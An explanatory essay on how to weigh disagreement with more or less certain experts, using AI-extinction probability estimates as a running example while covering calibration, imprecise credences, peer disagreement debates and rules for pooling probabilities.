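# Disagreeing with less certain experts: when to defer and when to criticise

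## What does it mean to be more uncertain than someone else?

Forecasters who disagree about the future often also differ in how certain they are. Philosophers study such cases as problems of disagreement and deference to experts, while statisticians study how to combine the opinions. These cases drew public attention when AI researchers began to give probabilities that AI will destroy humanity. Their estimates range from almost zero to near certainty, and several come with an admission that nobody really knows.

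Suppose that one AI safety researcher, Ruth, puts her P(doom) at 90% and another, Tom, puts his at 10%. P(doom) is the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Suppose Ruth and Tom both mean extinction before 2100, so that they are answering the same question. Some real estimates are close to theirs. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has given 99.99%, and Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts extinction within a decade at over 10%.

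Tom is 90% confident that AI will not cause extinction this century, exactly as confident as Ruth is that it will. Many listeners would still call Tom more uncertain, because Ruth sounds convinced and he sounds as if he is keeping a possibility open. Inside an AI lab, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a P(doom) of 10% can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty".

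### Some terms

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Tom's credence in extinction is 0.1, and most people's credence that a tossed coin will land heads is 0.5.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on 70 of them, she is well calibrated at that level. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

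The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy as the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Ruth would score (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if AI causes extinction before 2100 and 0.81 if it does not, and Tom's scores would be the reverse. If extinction happens, nobody will be alive to record either score. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tests forecasters by fixing a measurable event, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls this method "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is human extinction.

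An epistemic peer is someone about as well informed and as good at judging the question as you are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives the example of Janice and Danny, two students who often get different answers to the same mathematics problem. When they differ, Janice is right 40% of the time, Danny 40%, and neither the remaining 20%. Peers need not match in every respect, since one may know more while the other has spent longer on the problem or has fewer biases. An expert here is someone better placed than you to judge the question. For example, a sportswriter who has written several books on baseball history is better placed than a casual fan to say who was the greatest player.

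Deference means adopting an expert's opinion, wholly or partly, because it is theirs and not because you have checked the reasons. A patient defers when she adopts her surgeon's estimate of a 5% risk of complications without reading the trials.

### Five kinds of uncertainty

The simplest meaning of "more uncertain" is having a probability nearer 50%. Information theory measures this with entropy, which for a yes-or-no question with probability *p* is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). Entropy is the amount of information, in bits, that a person expects to gain from learning the answer. It is highest at 50%, where it equals 1 bit, and falls to 0.88 bits at 30% and 0.47 bits at 10% or 90%. By this measure, Ruth and Tom are equally uncertain, and a colleague at 30% is much more uncertain than either.

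That tie depends on treating 50% as the neutral point, and few people would start there for extinction. Suppose that before looking at any arguments about AI, someone gave extinction by a new technology one chance in 10,000, or odds of 1 to 9,999. To reach Tom's odds of 1 to 9, that person needs evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by about 1,100. Moving from Tom's odds to Ruth's 9 to 1 multiplies them by only 81. From that starting point, Tom has already accepted most of the case for alarm, and his 10% is a strong claim. If the starting probability is 1%, Tom needs a factor of only 11, and Ruth's extra step is much the larger. Much of the disagreement over whether 10% is a cautious figure is therefore about which starting probability to use. The figure does not sound cautious to people outside the labs. Axios compared it to a head of safety at Boeing announcing a one-in-ten chance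 that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. It is also high compared with the estimate from the AI forecasters that Harford describes, which put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%.

People also call a forecast uncertain when it spreads widely over dates or quantities. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, guesses that the Mediterranean covers 300,000 square kilometres and expects to be off by an order of magnitude. The true figure is about 2.5 million. Yet someone with a guess that loose can be nearly certain that the Mediterranean is bigger than Lake Geneva. Because people can be unsure of a date or quantity but sure of a yes-or-no answer, Ruth, who at first seems more certain than Tom, may be less certain than he is about dates. She may have no idea when extinction will come; if she spreads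 her 90% evenly over the seven decades from 2030 to 2100, she gives each decade only about 13%. Tom may believe that nearly all the danger falls in the 2030s and that humanity is safe if it gets through them.

A single number may be the wrong way to describe a belief. An imprecise credence is a belief state represented by a range or set of probabilities, such as the range from 0.1 to 0.4, which is Mahtani's example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this to a committee inside one person's head, whose members each hold a precise probability. The person's definite opinions are whatever all the members agree on. If you know a coin is fair, every member holds 0.5 for heads, but if you don't know the coin's bias, the members' probabilities cover everything from 0 to 1. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (Benétreau-Dupin, 2018) quotes the philosopher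 James Joyce, who defends such models by arguing that beliefs should be no more definite than the evidence for them.

In *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a doctoral researcher on AI risk gives a probability of 5% to 95% that AI of at least human level will arrive within 10 to 40 years, and 0.1% to 95% that there will be a permanent catastrophe if it does. Multiplying the two lower ends and the two upper ends gives a range from 0.005% to about 90%, which includes both Tom's and Ruth's credences. Having such a wide range differs from having a credence of 50%. Averaging Ruth's and Tom's credences gives 50%, while putting them both on the committee gives a range from 10% to 90%. A person with a precise credence must find at least one side of any bet acceptable, whereas a person with a wide range can decline both.

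Adam Elga thinks this freedom is a fault. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), he argues that a perfectly rational agent always has perfectly sharp probabilities. He considers two bets offered one after the other. The first pays $15 if a claim is true and costs $10 if it is false, and the second reverses those terms, so taking both earns $5 for certain. A person whose credence runs from 10% to 90% may refuse each bet because some members of the committee expect to lose on it, and so may miss out on the $5. Defenders of ranges need a rule that prevents this. They also have to admit that a wide range does not always mean thin evidence, since it can come from two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other as well as from a total lack of information.

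Being more uncertain may also mean having a credence that would change more easily. Lewis calls resistance to such change resilience. He contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether it is before noon in a place you have never heard of. Both may get 50%, but a few seconds of searching will move the second credence close to 0 or 1, while no ordinary research will shift the first. Resilience can also differ between two credences about the same coin. Someone who has seen no tosses, and who treats every possible bias as equally likely, has a credence of 1/2 in heads, and seeing one head raises it to 2/3. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the same person's credence is again 1/2, but one more head raises it only to about 0.505.

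Resilience depends partly on the number itself. *Disentangling some important forecasting concepts terms*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes ten people who each take one of five red and five green dice. Dice of one colour land on six half the time, but nobody knows which colour, and the other dice are normal. The last person to roll begins with a credence of 1/3 in getting a six, and knows that after watching the nine other rolls their credence will probably be close to 1/2 or to 1/6. The 1/3 is the average of those two. A coherent person's present credence always equals the average of the credences they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. This limits how much someone with an extreme credence can expect to change their mind. Nobody can coherently hold 0.1% and also see a 10% chance of moving to 10% by the end of the year, since that possibility alone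 would make their present credence at least 1%. For the same reason, Ruth, at 90%, can allow at most a one in nine chance that further study will bring her down to 10%, and Tom, at 10%, can allow at most the same chance that it will take him up to 90%. A colleague at 50% could expect much bigger swings than either. Resilience can still vary widely within these limits, since Tom's 10% might rest on years of work or on a quick guess.

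Some people answer "I don't know". In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medallist, wrote that he was "far too uncertain" to persuade anyone of a particular position, and he gave no figure of his own. He had still joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical AI safety, because he did not know how worried he ought to be and the stakes were so high. His "I don't know" therefore does not seem to mean that he thinks the probability is negligible.

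One reading is that Tom is suspending judgement, neither believing nor disbelieving the claim after considering it. People who insist on precise credences reply that 50% already expresses this, because it has the most entropy. That works tolerably for coins but badly in other cases. In another example of Elga's, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How confident should you be that the next object is toothpaste? No number is obviously neutral. The number also depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Treating extinction and survival as equally likely gives extinction a probability of 1/2, but if you divide survival into survival with and without human control and treat all three outcomes equally, extinction gets 1/3. The philosopher John Norton also requires, and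 Benétreau-Dupin agrees, that anyone who is ignorant about whether a claim is true be equally ignorant about whether it is false. A 10% credence in extinction is a 90% credence in its absence, so Tom's "10%" can't mean that he has no idea.

*Disentangling some important forecasting concepts terms* argues that people who say "nobody knows the probability" are confusing a best estimate with a resilient one, or with one whose justification an audience can easily follow. A person can have a best estimate that is neither. The paper also argues that people who decline to estimate a risk often act as though it were zero. This argument has some merit, because people can suspend judgement about what to believe but still have to act one way or another. A doctor who cannot tell whether surgery or medication is better for a patient may believe neither claim, but if she deliberates for days, the patient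 has in effect gone without surgery.

### Uncertainty held and uncertainty expressed

So far Ruth and Tom have said what they think. Real experts often say something slightly different from what they think, and a listener has only their words to go on. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* retells a story from before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. An adviser wrote that the plan had a "fair chance" and later said he had meant 25%. President Kennedy took the phrase to mean better odds than that.

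Giving numbers narrows the gap between what people believe and what they say, but does not close it. Hubinger's "over 10%" is consistent with both 11% and 90%. Rounding also loses information: Lewis points out that cutting a 12% estimate to 10%, perhaps out of modesty, changes it by a sixth. He recommends giving the unrounded number together with its resilience. His model sentence gives a famine a 12% chance and adds that five more hours of work would probably move the estimate by six percentage points. The audience can also affect the number people give. In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one forum member recalls two conversations with people likely to be put off by high figures, and noticing afterwards that the probabilities they gave for transformative AI had been unintentionally and uncharacteristically low. This is one person's recollection, so it isn't evidence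 of how common the habit is, but it shows that even the speaker may not notice the difference at the time.

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern neural networks, shows how much a single estimate can leave out. He has put the risk at 10% to 20%, but Axios reported that he told CNN anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". So he offers a number while denying that it is resilient. In June 2024 he had also separated two credences that most people don't distinguish. His own view, based only on his own reasoning, was above 50%. His all-things-considered view, after adjusting for what others think, was 10% to 20%. A listener who heard only the lower range would have placed him near Tom.

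If Tom knows the subject better than Ruth does, she has to decide whether to defer to him and whether to criticise him. Deferring would mean lowering her credence from 90% towards his 10%, but she would need to know how far to lower it and whether it matters if he doubts his own judgement. She might criticise him because she thinks the evidence supports a firmer or a higher credence than his, or because she suspects that he holds a firmer one than he is willing to state. For either decision, she has to find out what kind of uncertainty lies behind his 10%.

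## Should you lose confidence when an equal is less sure than you?

Tom may know more about AI than Ruth does, or less. It is easier to start with two people who are equally good judges and ask what they should do when they find that they disagree. In the best-known example, from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), you and four friends finish dinner and agree to add a 20% tip and split the bill evenly. You work out in your head that each share is $43, but one of your friends calculates $45. The two of you have done this many times. You usually agree, and when you don't, she is right as often as you are. Neither of you is unusually tired, has drunk more than the other, or feels more confident than usual.

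Christensen thinks you should now find $43 and $45 about equally likely. He is a conciliationist, which means he thinks learning of a peer's disagreement should move you towards the peer's opinion. On the opposing steadfast view, you may sometimes keep your opinion despite the disagreement.

### The case for equal weight

You can't conclude that your friend slipped just because you have done the sum and got $43, since she can reason the same way from her $45. Christensen compares the two of you to a pair of watches of the same make, both reliable until now, yours showing 4:10 and hers 4:20. The mismatch is as much evidence that your watch is slow as that hers is fast, and it makes no difference which one you are wearing. He also imagines two weather forecasters with equal records who are about to study the same data. Asked beforehand which of them would be wrong if they disagreed, each should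 say that it was a toss-up. Each already knows that their own reasoning will seem convincing, so finding it convincing later gives them no new evidence about who is right.

These examples rest on a principle that philosophers call independence. Under this principle, you must set aside the disputed reasoning when you judge which of you is more likely to be mistaken. You may consider your friend's track record and how much wine she has drunk, but you may not argue that the answer is $43 and so she is wrong.

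Independence still lets you dismiss some answers. If your friend says that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill, Christensen thinks you can more or less ignore her. You have checked the answer against the total as well as doing the mental arithmetic, and she probably hasn't. That check is much more reliable than the arithmetic. Being very sure that she is wrong would not be enough by itself, as another of his examples shows. Your friend holds one of a million lottery tickets, and to find its number you have to add up three six-digit figures printed on it. You add them, see no match with the winning number, and are at least 99.9999% sure that she has lost. Then she adds them herself and announces that she has won. If she isn't joking, you should lose most of your confidence, because you both relied on mental addition and she is as good at it as you are. So being surer than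 a peer justifies keeping your confidence only if it is a sign that you used a better method.

In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), Elga defends the equal weight view. He argues that when you and someone you count as a peer reach opposite conclusions, you should think yourselves equally likely to be right. Suppose the two of you watch a long series of two-horse races and never learn the results. If you could be 70% confident of being right each time you disagreed, after 100 disagreements you would be more than 99.9% sure that you had been right more often than your peer. You would have concluded that you were the better judge without checking a single result. Elga calls this absurd, and it would be just as absurd if you really were the better judge.

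His exact rule is more flexible than its name suggests. Under it, you set aside your reasoning about the question and estimate how likely you would be to be right if you disagreed in these circumstances. That estimate should be your probability of being right. The circumstances can include how hot the room was, how much coffee each of you had drunk and how confident each of you felt. If you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather and the room was hot, you can favour your own answer.

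### Kelly's replies

Thomas Kelly first defended a strongly steadfast view. In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), he argued that once you have thoroughly examined the evidence and arguments, a peer's disagreement does not by itself make it less rational to keep your belief. He thought it mattered which of you had judged the evidence correctly. He asked readers to think of a philosophical puzzle that divides experts into two equal camps, and to imagine a world where, by chance, everyone who studied it had joined the same camp. The arguments would be identical in both worlds, so he thought a student should be equally confident in both.

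Christensen replies that real disagreement, unlike merely possible disagreement, makes it more likely that you have made a mistake. If 17 people who are expert at arithmetic were at the table and all got $45, it would be grossly irrational to stay as sure of $43 as before, even if $43 were correct. He also imagines a doctor who works out a dose and then learns that someone has given her a drug that makes 99% of people get such calculations wrong. She should have the dose checked even if she is in the 1% who still get them right.

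Kelly later gave up part of his position. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, he describes a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to one colleague after another, each of whom independently judges it unsound. The proof is sound, but Kelly now thinks she should become less confident in it. Her colleagues' verdicts are higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well someone has judged the evidence on a question.

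Kelly still rejects the equal split. Suppose you give a hypothesis 0.2, which is what the evidence supports, while a peer misreads the same evidence and gives it 0.8. On the equal weight view, as Kelly understands it, you should both move to 0.5 whatever the evidence was, so the evidence no longer counts once you have both formed opinions. In another of his cases, the evidence supports only 0.3, but one person gives the hypothesis 0.7 and another gives it 0.9. If they compare opinions and settle on 0.8, they seem to have earned a confident belief just by meeting someone who had made a similar mistake.

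Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, is that what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and people's opinions about it, and neither always counts for more. When many people have independently reached the same answer, their agreement can outweigh almost anything else, though students who take their view from one teacher add little to the teacher's opinion. But when a friend says your share of a bill is larger than the whole bill, the arithmetic outweighs her opinion.

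Kelly is right that someone who misreads the evidence has made a mistake that splitting the difference does not erase. Christensen can accept this. He says that a person who misjudges the evidence and then ignores a peer has made two mistakes, while a person who judges it correctly and ignores a peer has made only one. Kelly's view is hard to apply, because you would need to know which of you had read the evidence correctly, and that is what you disagree about. Kelly thinks people who reason well usually have some awareness that they have done so. That may be true of a mathematician checking a proof, but it is less plausible for someone forecasting events decades away.

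### Can you both be reasonable?

So far the argument has mostly assumed uniqueness, the thesis that a body of evidence supports only one attitude to a claim. Permissivists reject this thesis and think that two people can share all their evidence, reason faultlessly and still reach different conclusions.

Christensen imagines that you and a colleague are doctors treating a seriously ill patient, and that two theories could explain the symptoms. You have 65% credence in theory A because it is simpler, and your colleague has 65% credence in theory B because it fits the data slightly better. A permissivist might say that you are both reasonable and can agree to differ. But suppose theory A calls for an excruciating treatment. Christensen thinks it would be wrong to order it while admitting that the evidence supports your colleague's 35% credence in theory A just as well as your 65%.

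Kelly thinks that anyone who accepts the equal weight view must also accept uniqueness. If your credence is 0.7, a peer's is slightly lower, and you both recognise that either is reasonable, Kelly sees no reason for either of you to move. If uniqueness is true, one of you must be at fault, and if 0.7 is the right credence, your peer shows what Kelly calls "unreasonable diffidence". But Kelly doubts that evidence is ever that exact. Suppose the evidence only just justifies believing that it will rain tomorrow. You believe that it will, while a more cautious peer waits for slightly stronger evidence. Kelly doubts that your peer must be less reasonable than you are.

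Christensen no longer thinks that conciliationism and uniqueness are closely connected. In an interview with Richard Marshall, he imagines that you are more confident of rain than a fellow forecaster, and an oracle tells you both that your forecasts were perfectly rational. If your colleague's record in past disagreements is at least as good as yours, you should still become less confident of rain. The oracle has removed any doubt that you were rational, but you still have reason to doubt that you were accurate. This is a good answer to Kelly. If permissivism is true, you may have no grounds to criticise a less certain peer and still have good reason to move towards her view.

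### When you hold 0.9 and a peer holds 0.5

Suppose you give a claim a probability of 0.9 and a peer gives it 0.5. An equal split takes you both to 0.7, so you become less confident and your undecided peer has to become more confident. Kelly describes a similar case, in which an atheist who gives God's existence 0.1 meets an agnostic who gives it 0.5. On the equal weight view, they should both end up at 0.3, so the agnostic can't stay neutral.

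Conciliationism therefore does not favour the less certain side. It can seem to because people usually think of opponents who are confident in opposite directions. If Ruth, who puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 90%, and Tom, who puts it at 10%, were peers and split the difference, both would end up less certain, at 50%. If Ruth instead split the difference with a peer at 50%, both would end up at 70%, and the peer would now think that AI will probably cause human extinction.

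The Brier score gives one reason for choosing the midpoint. Suppose you have often said 0.9 when your peer said 0.5, and your average scores on those occasions are the same. Then the events must have happened exactly 70% of the time. You would have scored 0.01 seven times out of ten and 0.81 the other three, which averages 0.25, and your peer would have scored 0.25 every time. Someone who always said 0.7 would have beaten both of you, with an average of 0.21. Whenever two different probabilities score equally well over a set of events, the true frequency is halfway between them.

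This only works if you are equally accurate when you disagree in this way, and two forecasters with the same overall record might not be. Perhaps your peer is slow to commit herself, and the events that you put at 0.9 and she puts at 0.5 happen 85% of the time. Then, by Elga's rule, you should both move to 0.85, which means she should move much further than you. If those events happen only 55% of the time, you should make nearly all of the adjustment. Elga warns that his view does not generally mean averaging two people's probabilities, and other rules for combining them give different answers.

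On Kelly's total evidence view, how far each person should move also depends on what the evidence supports. If it supports 0.9, you should lower your confidence a little because a competent peer found it less convincing, but you need not go down to 0.7. If it supports 0.5, you were overconfident, and your peer can stay nearer to 0.5.

### The peer who suspends judgement

Some unsure people suspend judgement instead of giving a number. It isn't obvious that they disagree with someone who believes the claim. Jane Friedman, in *Suspended Judgment*, points out that we say one person believes *that* God exists and another is agnostic about *whether* God exists. The agnostic's attitude seems to be towards a question, and she hasn't said anything that contradicts the believer. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it as a disagreement when one person believes a claim and another suspends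 judgement. Ferrari, in *Disagreement and suspended judgement*, argues that someone who suspends judgement disagrees both with those who believe the claim and with those who disbelieve it.

The answer matters because many conciliationists advise people to suspend judgement when a peer disagrees. Palmira, in *A puzzle about the agnostic response to peer disagreement*, asks what happens when one peer has already suspended judgement. The believer has to give up her belief, but it is unclear what the agnostic should do. If she stays agnostic, only the believer has to change, and Palmira notes that supporters of the advice reject this option. If she must suspend her suspension of judgement, the advice undermines itself.

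Kelly avoids the problem by using credences, since there is a midpoint between 0.1 and 0.5 but none between disbelief and suspended judgement. This only helps if 0.5 fairly describes the agnostic's state of mind, and it may not if she thinks that no number is justified. Elga's rule is more useful here because it doesn't require the adviser to have a credence, and he says that it also covers advisers who suspend judgement. You ask how likely you would have thought the claim was, before working through it yourself, if you had known that you would end up confident and that she would look at the same evidence and decline to judge. The rule leaves open how someone without a credence should move towards you.

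The answer depends largely on why the other person is undecided. Suppose you are a detective and 90% sure that the gardener committed a murder. A colleague who has not opened the file says she has no idea who did it. Kelly's definition requires peers to be equally familiar with the evidence, so she is not your peer on this question, and her uncertainty gives you no reason to doubt yourself. Christensen gives a similar example, in which a friend thinks you may well have had cereal for breakfast, while you clearly remember eating bacon and eggs. You can ignore your friend's doubts because you were there.

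Now suppose your colleague has read the whole file as carefully as you have and still says she can't tell. She probably thinks the evidence doesn't settle the question, while you think it nearly does. You disagree about that whether or not she has contradicted you about the gardener. You should become less confident, and probably even if she read the file a little less thoroughly, since Christensen argues that someone with slightly worse evidence can still give you good reason to revise your view. If she is undecided because she has just heard that the main witness lied, she knows more than you do, and you should move most of the way to her view.

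She may also agree with you about the probabilities but have a stricter standard for belief. You could both think it 80% likely that the gardener did it, which is enough for you to believe it but leaves the question open for her. Then neither of you has a reason to change your credence.

### Does conciliationism undermine itself?

Many excellent philosophers reject conciliationism, so if conciliationists should move towards their peers, they should presumably become less confident in it. The steadfast view does not have this problem. Kelly was unsettled that people he respected disagreed with him about disagreement, but he did not think this gave him good reason to doubt his thesis.

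Christensen accepts that conciliationists should be less confident in their view, and admits that he is probably more confident in conciliationism than it allows. But he denies that this makes the view false. Suppose you reach a conclusion after thinking about a question for a few minutes while high, then learn that 100 smarter, better-informed and sober people have thought hard about it and independently rejected your conclusion. Almost everyone would agree that you should stop believing it. Yet if 100 such people rejected the principle behind that judgment, the principle would imply that you should stop believing it too. Any sensible rule about responding to evidence of your own mistakes can have this problem, so the problem can't show that all such rules are wrong.

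This answers the charge that conciliationism is incoherent, but leaves conciliationists unsure of their own rule. They can doubt the rule without going back to ignoring their peers. If you are at 0.9, a peer is at 0.5, and you think it about as likely as not that you should split the difference, it would be strange to stay at 0.9 as though you were certain that you shouldn't.

### Would anyone have firm views left?

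Informed people disagree about most questions in politics, religion and philosophy. If they all moved towards each other's views, few would have firm opinions on these subjects. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus welcomed this result, and some people similarly argue that disagreement among experts about AI calls for broad forecasts. Carter notes in *On Behalf of Controversial View Agnosticism* that critics call such a policy "spineless", partly because people's commitments on controversial matters are a large part of their social identity. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen was inclined to think he must have some insight into politics that his equally able opponents lacked, even though he could not communicate it.

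Christensen replies that van Inwagen needs some evidence of this insight besides the disagreement itself. He is willing to accept that philosophers should be much less sure of their views. Disagreement is common where evidence is poor or people are bad at assessing it, which is where confidence is least justified. Much of science and everyday knowledge would be untouched, because peers rarely disagree about it. He concedes that research may go better when people are irrationally attached to their own theories, but does not think this makes the attachment rational. Even Kelly, who rejects the equal weight view, thinks it quite plausible that most people are too confident about controversial subjects.

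Elga argues that the loss of conviction would be much smaller. His example is Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed related questions, such as whether humans have souls and whether rights are central to ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of them. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is less likely than she is to be right about it. Ann therefore doesn't count Beth as a peer on this subject, however intelligent and well informed Beth may be, and the equal weight view doesn't require Ann to give Beth's opinion as much weight as her own.

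One objection is that Ann should treat all these questions as one large disagreement and set aside all her views on it. Elga answers that if she set aside so much of her moral outlook, she would have no definite opinion left about how reliable Beth was, and his rule would yield no answer. She would have no basis for calling Beth either a peer or an inferior. Beth could also use the same argument to dismiss Ann. Diego Machuca, who defends a sceptical response to disagreement, argues by contrast that in real disputes we know too little about our own reliability or our opponents' to break the tie in our own favour, so suspending judgement seems appropriate.

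You can rarely establish that someone is your peer. The diners can because they have checked many earlier bills, and weather forecasters can compare their records. Kelly observes that such evidence is much harder to get for metaphysics, and that by a strict enough standard no two people are peers, just as no two people are exactly the same height. Ruth and Tom have no record of forecasting human extinction to compare. Each could look at the other's opinions on related questions, such as whether developers would notice a dangerous AI system in time, but they probably disagree about those too.

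Exact equality matters less than the word "peer" suggests, though. Christensen points out that you should doubt your figure for your share of the bill even when the person who disagrees is slightly less accurate at arithmetic than you. Even without showing that Tom is her equal, Ruth has reason to move towards him if, setting aside her own case for 90%, she would have expected him to be right in a fair share of their disagreements.

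## How far should a less certain opinion move your probability?

In the simplest version of the equal weight view, a person who gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and meets a peer who gives it 0.5 moves to 0.7. Other rules for pooling, or combining several people's probabilities into one, give 0.75 or leave the first person at 0.9. Elkin and Pettigrew point out in *Opinion Pooling* that no single rule suits every occasion. The choice depends mostly on what the two people knew before they met.

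### Three pooling rules

Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities. If two people hold *p* and *q*, the pooled probability is *wp* + (1 − *w*)*q*, where *w* is the weight the first person deserves. With equal weights, 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.70.

Geometric pooling uses odds, which are *p*/(1 − *p*). You multiply the two people's odds and take the square root (for *n* people, the *n*th root). A probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 and 0.5 is odds of 1, so the geometric mean is √(9 × 1) = 3, a probability of 0.75. The result differs greatly from the linear average when somebody's probability is close to 0 or 1. If Tom pools his 10% chance of human extinction with a sceptic's 0.01%, the linear average is about 5%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 0.3%.

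Multiplicative pooling multiplies the two people's odds without taking the root. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, defend it as a shortcut for people who learn each other's opinions but can't do the full calculation that probability theory requires. If their probabilities are *p* and *q*, the pooled probability is *pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)). For 0.9 and 0.5, the pooled odds are 9 × 1 = 9, which is a probability of 0.90. The undecided person therefore moves to 0.90, and the other person doesn't move.

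Ruth, at 90%, and Tom, at 10%, would meet at 50% under all three rules. Easwaran and colleagues think symmetrical examples like this have misled philosophers into thinking that equal weight requires averaging. Multiplication also gives two people equal weight, since swapping their numbers doesn't change the result.

Averaging and multiplying differ most when people lean the same way. Suppose you and a friend watch a horse race and, before you speak to each other, are each 80% sure that the same horse won. Averaging leaves you both at 80%, which treats your friend's agreement as no evidence. Multiplying your odds gives 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%. Easwaran and colleagues also use a case of Christensen's, in which a doctor is 97% sure of a dose and a colleague, working independently, is 96% sure of the same dose. Averaging would make the first doctor slightly less confident even though the colleague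 agrees. Multiplying takes both doctors above 99.8%.

Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, hold that a response to peers should never fall outside the range of the peers' opinions. The colleague is slightly more worried about a mistake than the doctor is, so on their view the doctor should not become more confident. They would be right if the colleague had only checked the doctor's working and shared its weaknesses. But the colleague did a separate calculation, so the dose is wrong only if both made mistakes and reached the same wrong answer, which is much less likely than one mistake.

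Linear pooling is also awkward because the result depends on the order in which you meet people. Someone at 0.3 who averages with a peer at 0.5 and then with another at 0.8 ends up at 0.6, but in the opposite order they end up at 0.525. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, conclude that linear pooling makes sense as a fair procedure for a group but not as a way to make the best use of the group's evidence. For that purpose they favour geometric pooling when people share their information and multiplication when each person's information is private.

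### Why multiplication treats 0.5 as no information

Multiplying your odds by an expert's odds assumes something about what experts tend to say. Suppose an expert rounds her probabilities to the nearest tenth. You assume that if a claim is true, the chance that she says a given number is proportional to that number, so she is nine times as likely to say 0.9 as 0.1. If the claim is false, you assume the chance is proportional to one minus the number. She is then nine times as likely to say 0.9 if the claim is true as if it is false, so by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, hearing 0.9 multiplies your odds by nine. She is equally likely to say 0.5 in either case, so hearing it doesn't change your odds.

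That is reasonable if she says 0.5 because she knows nothing about the question, but badly wrong if she knows a lot. In another example from Easwaran and colleagues, you have no idea when Bob's birthday is, so you give each day a probability of 1/365. Alice tells you it is either 8 April or 9 April, and gives each 0.5. If you apply the rule only to the claim that Bob was born on 8 April, her 0.5 counts as no information and you stay at 1/365, although she has ruled out 363 days. You need to apply the rule to all 365 dates together, which takes you to 0.5 for each of her two. You should adopt Alice's opinion completely, even though she is as uncertain as anyone can be about 8 April.

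An expert who gives human extinction a 50% chance may be more like Alice than like someone with no idea, since few people start at 50% on that question.

### Where the experts started

You learn nothing from an expert's probability if it is what she would have said anyway. Easwaran and colleagues imagine friends planning a beach trip in Southern California, where 80% of days are sunny. If one of them says the chance of sun on Saturday is 80%, the others learn nothing, but if she says 90%, she has probably seen a weather report.

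The probability someone holds before seeing the evidence in question is their prior. When two people share a prior and then collect separate evidence, multiplying their odds counts the prior twice, so you have to divide it out once:

pooled odds = first person's odds × second person's odds ÷ prior odds

Suppose Ruth and Tom both began at 50%. The prior odds are 1, so the pooled odds are (9 × 1/9) / 1 = 1, which is a probability of 50%. Now suppose they both began at 0.1%. The prior odds are 1/999, so the pooled odds are 1 / (1/999) = 999, which is a probability of 99.9%. This is higher than either of their estimates because both have evidence in favour. Tom's has multiplied his odds by 111, and Ruth's has multiplied hers by nearly 9,000. If their evidence really is separate, anyone who had both would be almost certain, so Tom's opinion should raise Ruth's probability even though his own is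 lower.

So Ruth can't tell from Tom's 10% alone whether to raise, lower or keep her 90%. If he started at 50%, his evidence divides her odds by nine, and she should drop to 50%. If he started at 10% and has learned nothing since, she should stay at 90%. If he started at 0.1%, she should go up. An expert's 50% is just as ambiguous, since he might have started at 90% or at 1%.

The blog post *Epistemic modesty* overlooks this. It argues that if two people share a prior and are equally intelligent, rational and well informed, but one is at 80% and the other at 20%, they must meet at 50% because their positions are symmetrical. The symmetry fails if their prior was 1% and they have seen different evidence, because both have moved up from the prior, and the pooled answer is 99%. The argument is much better if they have seen the same evidence, like Christensen's diners, who see the same bill.

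### When the experts have seen the same evidence

Pettigrew and Weisberg observe in *Geometric Pooling* that you usually hear an expert's conclusion without the evidence behind it. Multiplication is attractive because, at least for opinions about objective chances, it in effect adds the expert's evidence to yours. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) sets out to explain this result. If you already have all the expert's evidence, there is none to add.

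Two doctors both give a patient a 1% chance of having a disease. After seeing the same test result, they both raise it to 10%. Combining their estimates with the formula that divides out the prior gives 55%, which would be right if each doctor had seen a different test. Because they saw the same one, the answer is still 10%.

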